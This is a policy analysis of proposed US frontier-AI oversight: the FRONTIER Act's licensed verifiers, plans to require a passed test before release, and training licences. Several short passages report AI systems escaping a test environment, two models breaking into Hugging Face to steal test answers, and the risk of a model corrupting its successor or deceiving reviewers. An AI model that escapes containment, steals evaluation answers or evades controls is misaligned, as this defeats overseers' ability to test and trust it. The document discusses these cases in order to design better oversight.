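Fines for most breaches can reach $1 million, and each day counts as a separate violation. A company that refused to hire an IVO for a year could therefore owe up to $365 million. In Illinois, the maximum for a first violation is $1 million.

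### The yearly audit and the continuing assessment

The yearly compliance audit checks whether a large developer has followed its own safety framework, much as in Illinois, and the developer has the same 30 days to publish a redacted report. The auditor needs no licence, but its fee may not depend on the audit's result. Unlike Illinois, the federal government would set minimum requirements for the frameworks, so a developer could not pass the audit by promising almost nothing.

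An IVO would judge whether a very large developer's framework, management, monitoring and safeguards are adequate. If a company tested its model with a biology exam that covered only textbook facts, an IVO could report that the exam does not measure the practical help an attacker would want, and recommend a better test. The IVO would also have to assess the risks of the company's internal use of its models, which the bill treats the same way as the risks of release.

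But the bill does not expressly require an IVO to test a model itself. The under secretary would set minimum requirements for assessments and could make testing mandatory. Without such a rule, an IVO might base its verdict mainly on documents and interviews. The Massachusetts proposal is clearer because it would require evaluators to judge whether the models could contribute to a catastrophe.

### How a verifier gets and loses its licence

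An organisation that wants to become an IVO must submit a plan describing its tests and methods, how it will keep them up to date, how it will check that companies fix problems, and its staff's qualifications. The under secretary can grant a licence only after finding that the organisation is independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan is adequate. California's new IVO law creates a similar approval process.

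The requirement that IVOs be independent of the whole industry is hard to meet because most experienced evaluators have worked with AI companies. The bill leaves the details to the under secretary, who must at least require IVOs to disclose their funding and check their staff and leaders for conflicts. The bill also lets an IVO subcontract specialist work to an organisation that meets the same conflict rules. A large accounting firm could therefore hold the licence and hire a small biosecurity group to run the tests, which would help with the shortage of qualified people.

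Sexton warns that IVOs could become rubber stamps because the companies they assess would pay them. The bill bans compliance auditors from charging fees that depend on the result, but the ban doesn't cover IVOs. The under secretary could extend it to them, though it would be safer for Congress to do so in the bill.

Once hired, an IVO can demand unredacted records, staff interviews, access to systems and any other information it reasonably needs. A company may impose security rules only if they are narrowly tailored to protect its secrets, and the IVO must describe any important limit in its report. An IVO's access could support an AAL-3 audit if it had enough people to use it.

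The under secretary must revoke the licence of an IVO that misleads the government, seriously departs from its plan, loses its independence or relies on obsolete methods. An IVO also loses its licence if a model it verified turns out to lack acceptable protection, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, and the company's failure to carry out that remedy was the cause. This exception gives an IVO a strong reason to report its doubts, but it might also lead a nervous IVO to recommend every precaution it can think of, making the important ones harder to pick out.

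Revocation matters more because the bill shields IVOs from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they assessed. The only people who could sue are those seriously injured by an IVO's wilful misconduct and representatives of those killed by it, so a business could not sue over lost property. Those who could sue would need clear and convincing evidence, and would automatically lose if the IVO had met its obligations under the bill and its rules.

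Some protection from liability is sensible, since a single claim after a billion-dollar disaster could ruin an organisation of METR's size, and few would apply for a licence if they faced that risk. But the immunity goes further than it needs to, because a cap on damages would have kept some financial pressure on a careless IVO without threatening it with bankruptcy.

### One assessment from day to day

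The assessments would start slowly. The under secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and companies would have a year to hire an IVO after the first IVO with capacity for a client is licensed. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027 and that licence was issued on 1 January 2028, companies could wait until January 2029 to hire an IVO and might not receive a report until that July. The bill sets no deadline for issuing the first licence, so an under secretary who disliked the system could delay it indefinitely by licensing no one.

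After that, an IVO must report at least every six months. The latest dates for each step are:

- Day 0: The IVO sends its report to the under secretary and the company at the same time.
- Day 14: The company tells the IVO in writing how it will respond to the recommendations.
- Day 21: The IVO gives the company a signed opinion on whether the response is adequate.
- Day 30: The company sends the under secretary its formal response, including that opinion, and publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the original report.

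The government and the company receive the report at the same time, so the company cannot have it softened after reading the final text. Officials can also challenge the company's redactions. The under secretary then has 30 days to review them and can read the redacted passages. No one had that power in November, when Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

The process is weaker when the two sides disagree. Suppose an IVO reports that a company's monitoring misses half of the AI agents working inside the company. The company promises to fix this within a year, and the IVO replies on day 21 that a year is too long. The bill does not require the company to act faster, though later rules might. It also does not require the company to publish the IVO's reply, and an exemption from freedom of information law would probably keep the government's copy secret. The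 public would learn about the gap in monitoring but might not learn that the IVO had objected to the timeline for fixing it.

A faster route applies if an IVO decides that a model's safeguards are inadequate in a way that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The IVO must then refer the matter to the secretary of commerce as soon as practicable and within 72 hours.

### A new model between two reports

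Suppose an IVO files a favourable report on 1 February, so its next report is due by 1 August. If the company releases a much more capable model on 1 April, it does not need a new report from the IVO, but by that day it must publish its own report on the model, with the results of its risk assessments and the extent to which it used outside assessors.

The IVO can keep working between reports, and may have studied the new model while the company was using it internally. If it decides that its favourable finding no longer holds, it must send a supplemental report within seven days. If it reached that conclusion on 20 April and used the full week, the company would have until 4 May to respond, the IVO until 11 May to judge the response, and the company until 18 May to send both to the under secretary. By then the model would have been on sale for almost seven weeks.

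The under secretary would have received the supplemental report on 27 April and could order an extra assessment at any time. But the bill requires publication only of the regular reports, so the company's customers might not learn that the verdict had changed until after the August report.

This is still better than a purely fixed schedule like the one in Massachusetts, because an IVO can report a problem without waiting for the next due date. But a new model does not automatically trigger a report. The IVO must first notice that something has changed enough to overturn its earlier view, which may be difficult if the company tells it about the model late.

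### The power to stop a model

The secretary of commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. This power would cover training runs and apply to developers in all three tiers, and the secretary could use it without a referral from an IVO. An order would normally extend to modified copies of the model and to later models trained substantially on its outputs. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

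The secretary would start with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination. The company gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the secretary explains in writing why there is no time. The company can request a hearing within 10 days, and the secretary must decide the case within 30 days of the request. At the hearing, the secretary must share the information behind the order and show that adequate evidence supports it. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days.

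A final order requires a written finding with facts and reasons. It lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it any number of times, but each renewal requires a new finding. The company can challenge the order in the federal district court in Washington, but it stays in force unless the court suspends it. Until there is a final order, courts can review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds.

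If the bill had applied in the Fable 5 case, the secretary could have served a provisional order on Anthropic on 12 June 2026 that lasted until 27 July with no ordinary court review. The actual export controls ended on 30 June, so the bill would allow a longer shutdown than the one that caused such an outcry. But the government would have had to put its preliminary reasons in writing, which Anthropic says did not happen in June, list the conditions for lifting the order, and decide within 14 days on any request to lift it.

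Anthropic's main defence, that other companies' models could do the same things, might have failed under the bill. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk excludes publicly available information only if people can get it from a source "other than a foundation model" (a general-purpose AI model). However, the definition counts help with weapons only if that help is "not publicly available", which could favour a company whose rivals sell the same help. A court might have to decide how the two clauses fit together.

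The bill would also make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would partly close the route the government used against Fable 5, though an official could still impose export controls by giving another reason, such as keeping a technology from foreign rivals.

The word "imminent" limits the secretary less than it seems to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to a disaster. Read literally, this covers a present risk of a distant disaster. A secretary could argue that any model with a material chance of helping someone make a biological weapon meets the test today. *Congress moves at tech pace* criticizes the bill for letting officials see a lot but act only on large events.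 The threatened event does have to be large, but the bill may let officials act long before one is likely. Congress should specify how soon the harm must be expected, because both a cautious secretary and a hostile one could exploit the ambiguity.

### Whether the benefits outweigh the risk

IVOs would measure companies against "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) explains that safeguards meet this benchmark if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Reviewers would have to consider the size and probability of both the benefits and the risk.

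An invented example shows how this might work. A model brings society $20 billion in benefits a year and has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of helping to cause a disaster that kills a million people. If the reviewer values each life at $10 million, the expected loss is:

0.001 × 1,000,000 × $10 million = $10 billion

The model passes because its benefits are twice the expected loss, even though most people would probably want a much smaller chance of a million deaths. It would fail if the true probability were above 1 in 500. Nobody can yet estimate such probabilities accurately enough to tell 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 500, so two competent IVOs could reach opposite verdicts from the same evidence.

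The standard also ignores how easily a company could reduce the risk. If a $1 million filter would halve the danger in the example, the company could leave it out and still pass, because the benefits already exceed the expected loss. And it lets a more profitable or useful model carry more risk, although many of the people the model endangers will never use it. A better standard would also require any safeguard that costs much less than the harm it is likely to prevent.

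It is hard to avoid weighing benefits against risks. A rule that allowed no catastrophic risk would ban every capable model, and one that required "reasonable" safety would leave reviewers to make the same trade-off without saying so. Fathom, which promotes independent verification and where Ball was a fellow in 2025, praises the bill for setting one public standard while letting competing verifiers improve their methods. Several verifiers would be more useful if the under secretary also set common assumptions, such as how to treat very uncertain probabilities. Otherwise, companies could look for the IVO with the most optimistic assumptions.

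### Release without anyone's approval

Sexton's main criticism is that neither the FRONTIER Act nor the June draft requires anyone to decide before a model's public release whether to block it. The text supports him. A large developer's framework must explain how the company itself decides whether to release a model or use it internally. An IVO assesses that process, and the secretary can intervene, but if neither acts, the company may go ahead.

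He also thinks that leaving the decision to the secretary causes delay and exposes the decision to politics. Private verifiers are attractive partly because they could insulate the judgement from the White House, but under this bill an IVO that finds an imminent danger can only refer it to a member of the president's cabinet. IVOs would also find it harder than a government agency to get classified information about threats.

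The bill's supporters can answer that an IVO watching internal use could detect a dangerous model well before release, and that the secretary could then stop it. This is an advantage over the voluntary system, in which METR can criticise Anthropic but no official has to respond. However, the bill requires the IVO to send a referral only for "consideration", so the secretary does not have to act on it either. The arrangement would work best against an obvious and severe danger. It would work much less well for a model whose safety remains uncertain, because the company could release it while the experts were still arguing.

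### Support, opposition and prospects

Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsor the bill. Erin Houchin, a Republican from Indiana, pointed to an AI system that had broken out of its developer's test environment that week, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). Under the bill, a developer would have to report such a loss of control within 72 hours even if it harmed nobody. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat from Virginia, called the bill imperfect but said Congress needed one that could pass.

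Some campaigners who had doubts about the June draft viewed the new version more favorably. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of the auditing institute AVERI called it the strongest AI safety proposal to date, though she wanted further improvements. She welcomed its stronger auditing rules and narrower override of state laws.

The June draft would have blocked state rules on AI development for three years, including a California law that makes companies summarise their training data. The July bill's override covers only catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, but it has no end date. It forbids states to enforce "new substantive obligations" in those areas, and lawyers could argue about whether "new" exempts laws already in force, such as SB 53. State attorneys general could opt in to receive federal reports and sue companies that break the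 federal rules.

The override would also take effect immediately, while companies would have a year before their first federal compliance audit and probably longer before an IVO reported on them. States could lose their existing rules before the federal ones began to work. Congress could prevent this by delaying the override until each federal duty takes effect.

None of the largest AI companies appears to have taken a public position on the FRONTIER Act. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes OpenAI's own plan for a federal framework, which OpenAI published on 2 June, before either version of the bill. The bill would give OpenAI the single national standard it wants. Anthropic could reasonably argue either way about whether the bill is as strong as the state laws it would replace. The bill's licensed verifiers, with their right of entry, go beyond anything a state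 has enacted, but the bill lacks the compulsory pre-release tests that Anthropic favours.

The House referred the bill, H.R. 9925, to its energy and commerce committee and its science committee on the day it was introduced. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) later listed it as pending in the energy and commerce committee. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but that none had reached a vote of the full House by 17 September. The FRONTIER Act does not appear to have had such a vote by early December either. If its sponsors have to reintroduce it in January 2027, they could add a deadline for the first licence and a ban on fees that depend on an IVO's findings.

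## Plans to make a passed test the condition of release

Under the FRONTIER Act, a company could release a new model unless the secretary of commerce stepped in. Several plans from the summer of 2026 would instead require the most capable models to pass an outside test before release. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, set out the best-known plan on 14 July in a personal essay, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*.

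### Hassabis's standards body

Hassabis wants the United States to create a standards body for frontier AI like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) explains that membership of such bodies is compulsory, the industry pays for them, and their rules have the force of law. A federal agency, in FINRA's case the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises the body and hears appeals, which can then go to a federal court.

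AI companies would provide most of the new body's funding. Hassabis thinks it would need a lot of money to hire first-rate engineers and pay for computing power. Thomas estimates that one such engineer is paid roughly $1 million a year. The body's board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. The federal government would oversee the body, but Hassabis does not name an agency.

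The body would choose a set of benchmarks, which are standard tests of ability, and any model that scored high enough would count as a frontier model, regardless of its country of origin or whether people could download it. Weaker models would be exempt. This rule would cover a capable model trained with little computing power, which a computing-power threshold can miss. But a company can't run benchmarks on a model it has not yet trained, so the rule could not trigger a review of a training plan.

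Reviewers would test for dangerous skills in hacking and biology, and for attempts by AI agents to bypass their safeguards or deceive people. Federal agencies and the national laboratories would help with tests related to national security. At first the body would consult the companies when developing its tests, and update them perhaps every quarter. Later it would write secret tests of its own, so that developers could not train their models to pass them.

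At first, companies would voluntarily share their models up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", the government could make them compulsory, and a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies if the dangers became serious enough.

Hassabis does not say who would decide that the tests were robust enough, so the compulsory phase might never arrive. Companies that fund the body and help to write its tests could keep finding faults in them, often with good reason. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy warn in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that the science of measuring frontier models is immature and that early results should be trusted only provisionally. Two of them have held senior AI posts at the National Security Agency and at NIST.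 The three would rather certify a company's processes and its continuous monitoring than one model's score on one day. Congress could set a date for the compulsory phase, but the tests might not be good enough by then.

The essay also leaves open what happens when a company disputes a result, or when the reviewers need more than 30 days. Its proposal is still stricter than the one Google, Hassabis's employer, had published a month earlier. *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposes a similar body, but a company would only attest before releasing a new model that it had followed its own safety framework and applied appropriate standards. Outside auditors would check the company's procedures once a year and report to the body in confidence.

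### Who would control the tests

Credit-rating agencies took fees from the companies whose debt they rated, and they lost the public's trust in the 2008 financial crisis. To avoid a similar conflict of interest, Nguyen and colleagues would keep industry money away from anyone who defines what "safe" means. Companies could pay for shared testing tools under multi-year agreements that combine funding with access to their models, so that they could not quietly withdraw either. Thomas would collect the money from providers of computing power, which would reduce the influence of any single developer. He would also give independent members a majority on the board, as FINRA does with 12 public governors and 10 from the industry.

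Smaller developers fear that the largest companies will write rules to suit themselves. The head of Cohere, a Canadian AI company, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The fee for a test would probably hurt a young company much less than a month's delay or tests that its rivals had designed around their own products.

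Hassabis would exempt start-ups and universities below the frontier, which protects most small companies but not one about to catch up with the leaders. Thomas adds two protections for newcomers. The government supervisor would decide who counts as a frontier developer, and members would elect the industry's representatives on the board instead of each large company holding a seat.

Another fear is that the president would control the regulator. In June the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president can dismiss the heads of independent agencies, except at the Federal Reserve. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argues that any federal AI regulator would therefore answer to the president. In September Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". A president with that view could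 use a power over releases to punish one company or spare another. The Fable 5 order has already shown how little officials may explain when they withdraw a model.

The Treasury has worked on its own FINRA-style plan. Thomas, citing Bloomberg, says the new body would report to the SEC, while Gadinis says it would report to a Treasury official. The president could dismiss the supervisor in either case. Thomas relies on the private board for independence, because only the board could remove its own members. But he also says the Constitution does not let a private body's rules take effect without government approval. A president could therefore block a strict rule, though it would be harder to interfere with the result of one company's test.

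Gadinis would instead have an independent board write the safety standards, much as private boards do for accounting, and have outside auditors check that companies meet them. Such a board would be safer from political pressure, but it could not block a model's release by itself. A body with that power needs the government's authority, so it cannot be fully independent of the president.

### Three other rules for release

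In his August memo for Third Way, Sexton proposes barring companies from releasing a model that fails review. Either CAISI or a licensed private verifier would decide, after consulting the intelligence agencies. The reviewers would have to answer one question, "Is this model safe to release?", but Sexton does not define "safe" or set a deadline for the answer. A block would last for a limited time and be as reversible as possible.

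A blocked model can't help anyone, including people who would use it to find and repair weaknesses in their own networks. Government agencies can also be slow. Sexton gives the example of a sunscreen ingredient that people in Europe and Asia had used for years before the Food and Drug Administration approved it in June 2026. To deal with delay, he proposes releasing models in stages, starting with trusted defenders of critical infrastructure. Gadinis recounts that Anthropic voluntarily did something similar in April, when it gave its most capable model only to a small group of cybersecurity partners. Staged release works well for a national electricity company, but it is less useful to a small town's water utility or a volunteer who maintains a widely used program, since neither is likely to be in the first group.

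OpenAI's plan for a federal framework, published in early June, would make testing compulsory but would not give CAISI the power to block a release. Khan reproduces the text with a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology. Once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, the most capable models would have to undergo its evaluation before public release. CAISI would assess a model's abilities, safeguards and remaining risks, and recommend changes. The company would publish the findings and its response, then decide whether to release the model. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law because it lacked people or equipment, the company could release the model without penalty.

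OpenAI wants to avoid a single gatekeeper and to keep companies free to release improved models step by step. Khan considers the first aim legitimate but objects that the test would bind companies least when CAISI was busiest. A company would still face bad publicity and possible liability for severe harm, but neither can undo a catastrophe. Khan suggests giving CAISI a limited extension when it runs late. The law would also need to pause CAISI's deadline when a company is slow to answer questions, or companies could help cause the delays that free them from the test.

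OpenAI's and Anthropic's plans appear to differ on whether the government could block a model's release, a difference that is easy to overlook in summaries of the industry's position. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Altman, Amodei and Hassabis broadly agreed on a body that could limit access to models it judged too dangerous. OpenAI's text gives CAISI no such power. Anthropic's plan, published eight days later, would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that fails testing, according to Khan.

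In August, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the advocacy group that had criticised SB 53 for lacking verification, published *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*. It proposes that a federal regulator set minimum standards for five kinds of danger: weapons of mass destruction, hacking, automated AI research, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Each developer would write a safety framework that met these standards and specified which test results would oblige it to add safeguards or stop. The rules would cover companies that had trained a model with at least 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. They would apply to models used internally as well as those released publicly.

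Government examiners would check whether a company followed its framework and whether the framework was good enough. Private verifiers might later help check compliance, but they would never judge the framework itself. Companies would pay verifiers through a fund run by the regulator, and no verifier could earn more than a set share of its income from one developer. These two rules address the conflict of interest in the FRONTIER Act more directly than the bill itself does.

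ARI does not expressly require a passed test before each release, but if anyone disputes whether a safeguard is adequate, the company should halt development or release until the dispute is over. ARI sets no time limit on the halt, so an examiner with a weak objection could delay a launch for months. Its emergency orders would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend them. The ordinary dispute rule could therefore stop a model for longer than the emergency power, with less scrutiny from judges.

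| | Hassabis | Third Way | OpenAI | ARI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides on release | The standards body, once its tests are compulsory | CAISI or a licensed verifier | The developer | The developer, within federal standards |
| By what standard | A pass in the body's tests | Whether the model is "safe to release" | The developer's own judgement, after CAISI's findings | Federal minimum standards and the developer's framework |
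| Within what time | Submission up to 30 days before release | No deadline for the review; any block is temporary | A deadline set by law | Scheduled examinations; no deadline for disputes |
| If the review runs late | Not specified | Not specified | The developer may release | Not specified |
| If people disagree about the result | Not specified | Not specified | The developer decides and publishes its response | Release halts until they settle the dispute |

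### One uncertain result under each plan

Suppose a company gives reviewers a new model on 1 May and plans to release it on 31 May. The model is unusually good at finding flaws in software, so hospitals and electricity companies want to use it to protect their networks. The reviewers also test whether it helps beginners with a laboratory procedure that someone could use to make a biological weapon. With the model, 14 of 40 beginners succeed (35 per cent), compared with 8 of 40 who work without it (20 per cent). The difference of 15 percentage points exceeds the limit of 10 for a pass.

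With groups this small, much of the difference could be chance. The usual 95 per cent margin of error, in percentage points, is:

100 × 1.96 × √(0.35 × 0.65 / 40 + 0.20 × 0.80 / 40) ≈ 19

The true effect could therefore plausibly lie between −4 and 34 points. A reviewer who goes by the best estimate would fail the model, while one who wants firm proof of danger would pass it. A trial with four times as many people could not finish by 31 May. It would halve the margin of error to about 10 points, but if the difference stayed at 15, the range would be 5 to 25, which still includes the limit.

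During the voluntary phase of Hassabis's plan, the company could release the model on schedule. In the compulsory phase the model would need a pass, so on a literal reading an inconclusive result would keep it off the market. The standards body would have to decide beforehand whether an inconclusive result counts for or against the company. Thomas suggests extra testing for borderline models. If the company contested the finding, the two sides would try to settle, and formal appeals would go to the board, the supervisor and a court. Companies now replace their models every few months, so a model might be replaced before a full appeal is over.

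Sexton's plan suits this model best, because the model's benefits and dangers come from different skills and mostly concern different users. CAISI could block public release for, say, 60 days while it ran the larger trial, and let hospitals and electricity companies use the model in the meantime. But CAISI might still have the same doubt on day 60, after the larger trial. If the block then expired automatically, the company could release the model by default after a two-month delay. If CAISI could instead renew the block without new evidence, the temporary block would become a ban.

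Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI might recommend a stronger filter on biology questions. The company could decline and release the model on 31 May, but it would have to publish the result and its reasons, so customers would know about CAISI's concern. If CAISI had not finished by the legal deadline, there might be no finding to publish. But the plan would also bar federal agencies from using frontier systems that had not been through a recognised evaluation, so a company with large government contracts would still have a reason to wait.

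ARI's plan would have required the company to say in advance what it would do. If the company's framework called for a stronger filter whenever the best estimate exceeded 10 points, the company would have to add the filter, without any argument over the margin of error. If the examiners then doubted that the filter worked, the release would stop while they and the company argued about it. In a later phase of the plan, a private verifier and a government team would both examine the model. If their findings differed markedly, there would be a further review, and the government would make the final decision.

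A law could combine these rules by making each company commit in advance to the safeguards that particular test results would trigger, as ARI proposes, and letting defenders use the model early, as Sexton proposes. It could also give late reviewers one extension, as Khan suggests, after which a named official would have to decide and give reasons. The company would know the latest date it could expect an answer, and doubt alone would not be sufficient grounds for releasing or banning the model.

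### Models that people can download

If the company publishes this model's weights, users can run it without the filter. Reviewers would have to judge the downloadable version without its safeguards, so the same model might pass as an online service and fail as a download.

That would heavily burden companies that publish their models, and the researchers and small businesses that rely on them. The result is still fair, because the two kinds of release carry different risks. Hassabis would apply his tests to both kinds but does not say whether the pass mark should differ. The open-source representatives he proposes for the board could at least argue the case there.

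A late review also matters more for open-weight models. Under OpenAI's rule, a company could publish the weights the day after CAISI missed its deadline, and if CAISI found a serious danger a week later, it would be too late. Of Sexton's reversible decisions, only a decision to block release could be reversed here, because officials cannot take back copies that people have downloaded. Incident reporting is a poor substitute for review because, as Khan points out, developers cannot see what people do with their copies. There is therefore a strong case for requiring a finished review before a company publishes weights, even if the law lets hosted models go ahead when reviewers are late.

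Foreign models are harder to control, because their developers may never submit them for testing. Thomas would put the duty on businesses that run them in the United States. The government would test open models at public expense and keep a register of those that passed. A business could use only registered models, and would have to declare that it had not weakened their safeguards, under threat of a penalty. Cloud companies could not offer a closed foreign model without a certificate.

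Thomas admits that a determined individual could still get an unregistered model, but he argues that businesses account for most of the use and much of the risk. That may be true of everyday harms, but for biological weapons a single determined person may be the main worry. American rules could slow the spread of a dangerous foreign model, but preventing its publication would require an agreement with the country it came from.

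### The companies' own authority

On 15 September OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body based on Hassabis's idea. Later that month The Information reported that the three companies would go ahead without government oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relays the report and gives the body's provisional name. The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order did not win enough support within the administration. They hoped to launch the authority by early 2027. It would set standards for pre-release testing and incident reporting, and certify outside auditors.

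Nobody has said what the authority could do to a member that ignored a bad result. Without a law, a company could leave, and its competitors would not have to join. Rivals that agree to hold back one another's products may also be breaking competition law. Thomas wants Congress to grant an exemption for cooperation on safety. Until then, he suggests, the president could use the Defense Production Act, a law on industry and national defence, to sponsor a voluntary agreement that would protect the companies from antitrust claims. Such an agreement would involve the White House again, although the companies had decided to build the authority without it.

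## Review before training begins

Most plans for deciding on release start with a finished model. ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of superintelligent AI, wants developers to need a government licence before they train one. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a short plan for the United States, describes three licences:

- A training licence, for developers who want to train a model with more than 10^25 operations.
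- A compute licence, for cloud companies and data centres that run at more than 10^17 operations a second. They would have to track their hardware and check who their customers are, much as banks do.
- An application licence, for developers who build products on a licensed model. They would declare the product's purpose and sector. Approval would be automatic for a product much like one already licensed, if it added no significant new abilities.

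The training threshold is the same as the EU's, but developers would have to wait for permission, while the EU only requires them to notify it. The compute threshold is very low. By the European Commission's figures, about 100 of Nvidia's H100 chips would reach it, and they would need more than six years to perform 10^25 operations. The low threshold would make it hard to hide a large training run in small data centres, but many universities and ordinary businesses would probably need a licence for their machines.

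An applicant for a training licence would have to present a detailed plan for reducing the risks of developing and using the model, including how to shut the model down if it proved too dangerous. In a version for other countries, ControlAI adds that the plan must match the commitments companies made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. The regulator could withdraw licences, delete AI systems and prosecute developers who built systems with forbidden abilities.

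The American regulator would be an independent agency run by commissioners. The president would nominate them, the Senate would confirm them, and neither party could hold more than a bare majority. An AI Security Board of experts would set the thresholds and could order a shutdown. ControlAI modeled the agency on the Securities and Exchange Commission, so after the Supreme Court's June ruling the president could dismiss the commissioners.

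ControlAI does not specify how much risk is acceptable, so a regulator could approve any well-written plan or refuse them all. It also does not specify how long the regulator has to decide or whether a refused applicant can appeal.

### Harm before release

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face involved two OpenAI models that were trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. Nolan reports that one was the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol (*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). The other was a more capable research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so a law requiring tests only before release would not have applied to it.

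A reviewer could have asked how OpenAI would contain its test environments and made better containment a condition of the training run, even though they could hardly have predicted the break-in from a training plan.

Theft is another reason to review early, because a model's weights are worth stealing as soon as the model is good, and a reviewer who finds poor security after training may be too late. Companies also use new models internally. By June, Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of Anthropic's internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) share Apollo Research's worry that a model doing such work could corrupt its successor before anyone tests it for release.

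### What reviewers can examine

Before a run starts, a reviewer has six main kinds of evidence:

- **The computing plan.** The number of chips, their location and the length of the run show how large the model could be. In United Nations' *Verification of frontier AI* (2025), a science brief, computing power is one of the most promising areas for checking what developers do.
- **The data.** Reviewers can search it for material such as detailed virology protocols and ask the developer to remove some of it.
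- **Security.** Specialists can attack the company's systems and test its defences against dishonest staff before there are any weights to steal.
- **Earlier models.** If the company's last model attacked outsiders in tests, the company should be able to explain what it has changed. Small versions of the new model can show whether the change works.
- **Forecasts.** The developer can predict the new model's test scores, with a range for each. Comparing these predictions with the results would show how far to trust its next forecast.
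- **Stopping points.** The developer can commit to pausing if the model reaches particular scores. Such a promise is easier to get before the company has spent the money.

*Coordinated Pausing* cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93 per cent agreed that laboratories should pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. It is harder to agree on what counts as "sufficiently dangerous" in time to write the definition into a licence.

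Reviewers can directly check a developer's hardware, data and security arrangements because these already exist when the developer applies. For the new model's abilities, which don't exist yet, they have to rely on forecasts, and even a good forecast can miss important abilities.

### What a scaling law leaves out

Developers can often predict a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token of a text. Loss tends to fall smoothly as computing power grows, a pattern known as a scaling law. Suppose it falls as computing power to the power −0.05. Ten times the computing power then multiplies the loss by:

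10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89

A loss of 2.0 would fall to about 1.78. In the usual units, this means the probability the model typically gives to the correct token rises from about 13.5 to 17 per cent. Because this is an average over every kind of text in the test, it does not show whether the model has learned to explain why a virology experiment failed.

Abilities can also seem to appear suddenly when the skills behind them improve gradually. If a cyberattack takes eight independent steps, all of which must succeed, a model that completes each step 60 per cent of the time will complete the whole attack about 2 per cent of the time (0.6^8). At 80 per cent a step, the success rate for the whole attack rises to 17 per cent, and at 90 per cent it reaches 43 per cent. A reviewer who saw only a small model's 2 per cent success rate might dismiss the danger, so licence applications should include results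 for each step.

Forecasts help only with attacks that someone has thought to test. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) warns that more capable models are likely to have dangerous abilities not seen in existing ones. Later training and better tools can add more such abilities. Reviewers would therefore do better to use forecasts to set conditions for a training run, such as how strong its security must be, than to judge whether a model will be safe.

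### One approval or several checks

Reviewers could correct a bad forecast if they tested the model while it trained. *Frontier AI Regulation Blueprint* outlines a scheme in which outside evaluators receive saved versions of a model and the national regulator keeps a log. If development has to stop, the company tells the regulator, publishes a warning and funds research into the behaviour that caused the stop. In November 2026, California's officials also recommended testing during training. ControlAI wants its proposed regulator to monitor development repeatedly but sets no checkpoints.

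The table shows how checks might work for a model that needs 1.2 × 10^26 operations over eight weeks.

| Time of the check | What reviewers could catch | What they would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Before the run | Weak security, dangerous data, vague stopping points | Abilities that nobody forecast |
| Day 14, a quarter of the way through | Chips or data missing from the plan; scores already above the forecast | Abilities that appear later |
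| Day 28, halfway | Unexpectedly fast improvement, with time left to stop | Habits learned in further training |
| Day 56, the end of the large run | Knowledge useful for weapons or hacking | Skill at long tasks, which further training often improves |
| During further training | Cheating on tasks, deception, attempts to get around controls | Behaviour that appears only in real use |

Training doesn't have to stop for each check, because reviewers can test a saved copy of the model. But if a test begins on day 14 and takes five days, the model will have received over a third more computation by the time the result arrives. The stopping points would need a margin to allow for this. Testers would also have to give the copy some quick extra training, because a half-trained model that can't follow instructions may be much more capable than its answers suggest.

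A single approval before training costs less than repeated checks and leaves the developer freer to change its methods. It might be enough for a model much like one that reviewers have already studied. But approval for a training run ten times larger than any before it would rest mostly on guesswork, so the licence should require later checks.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

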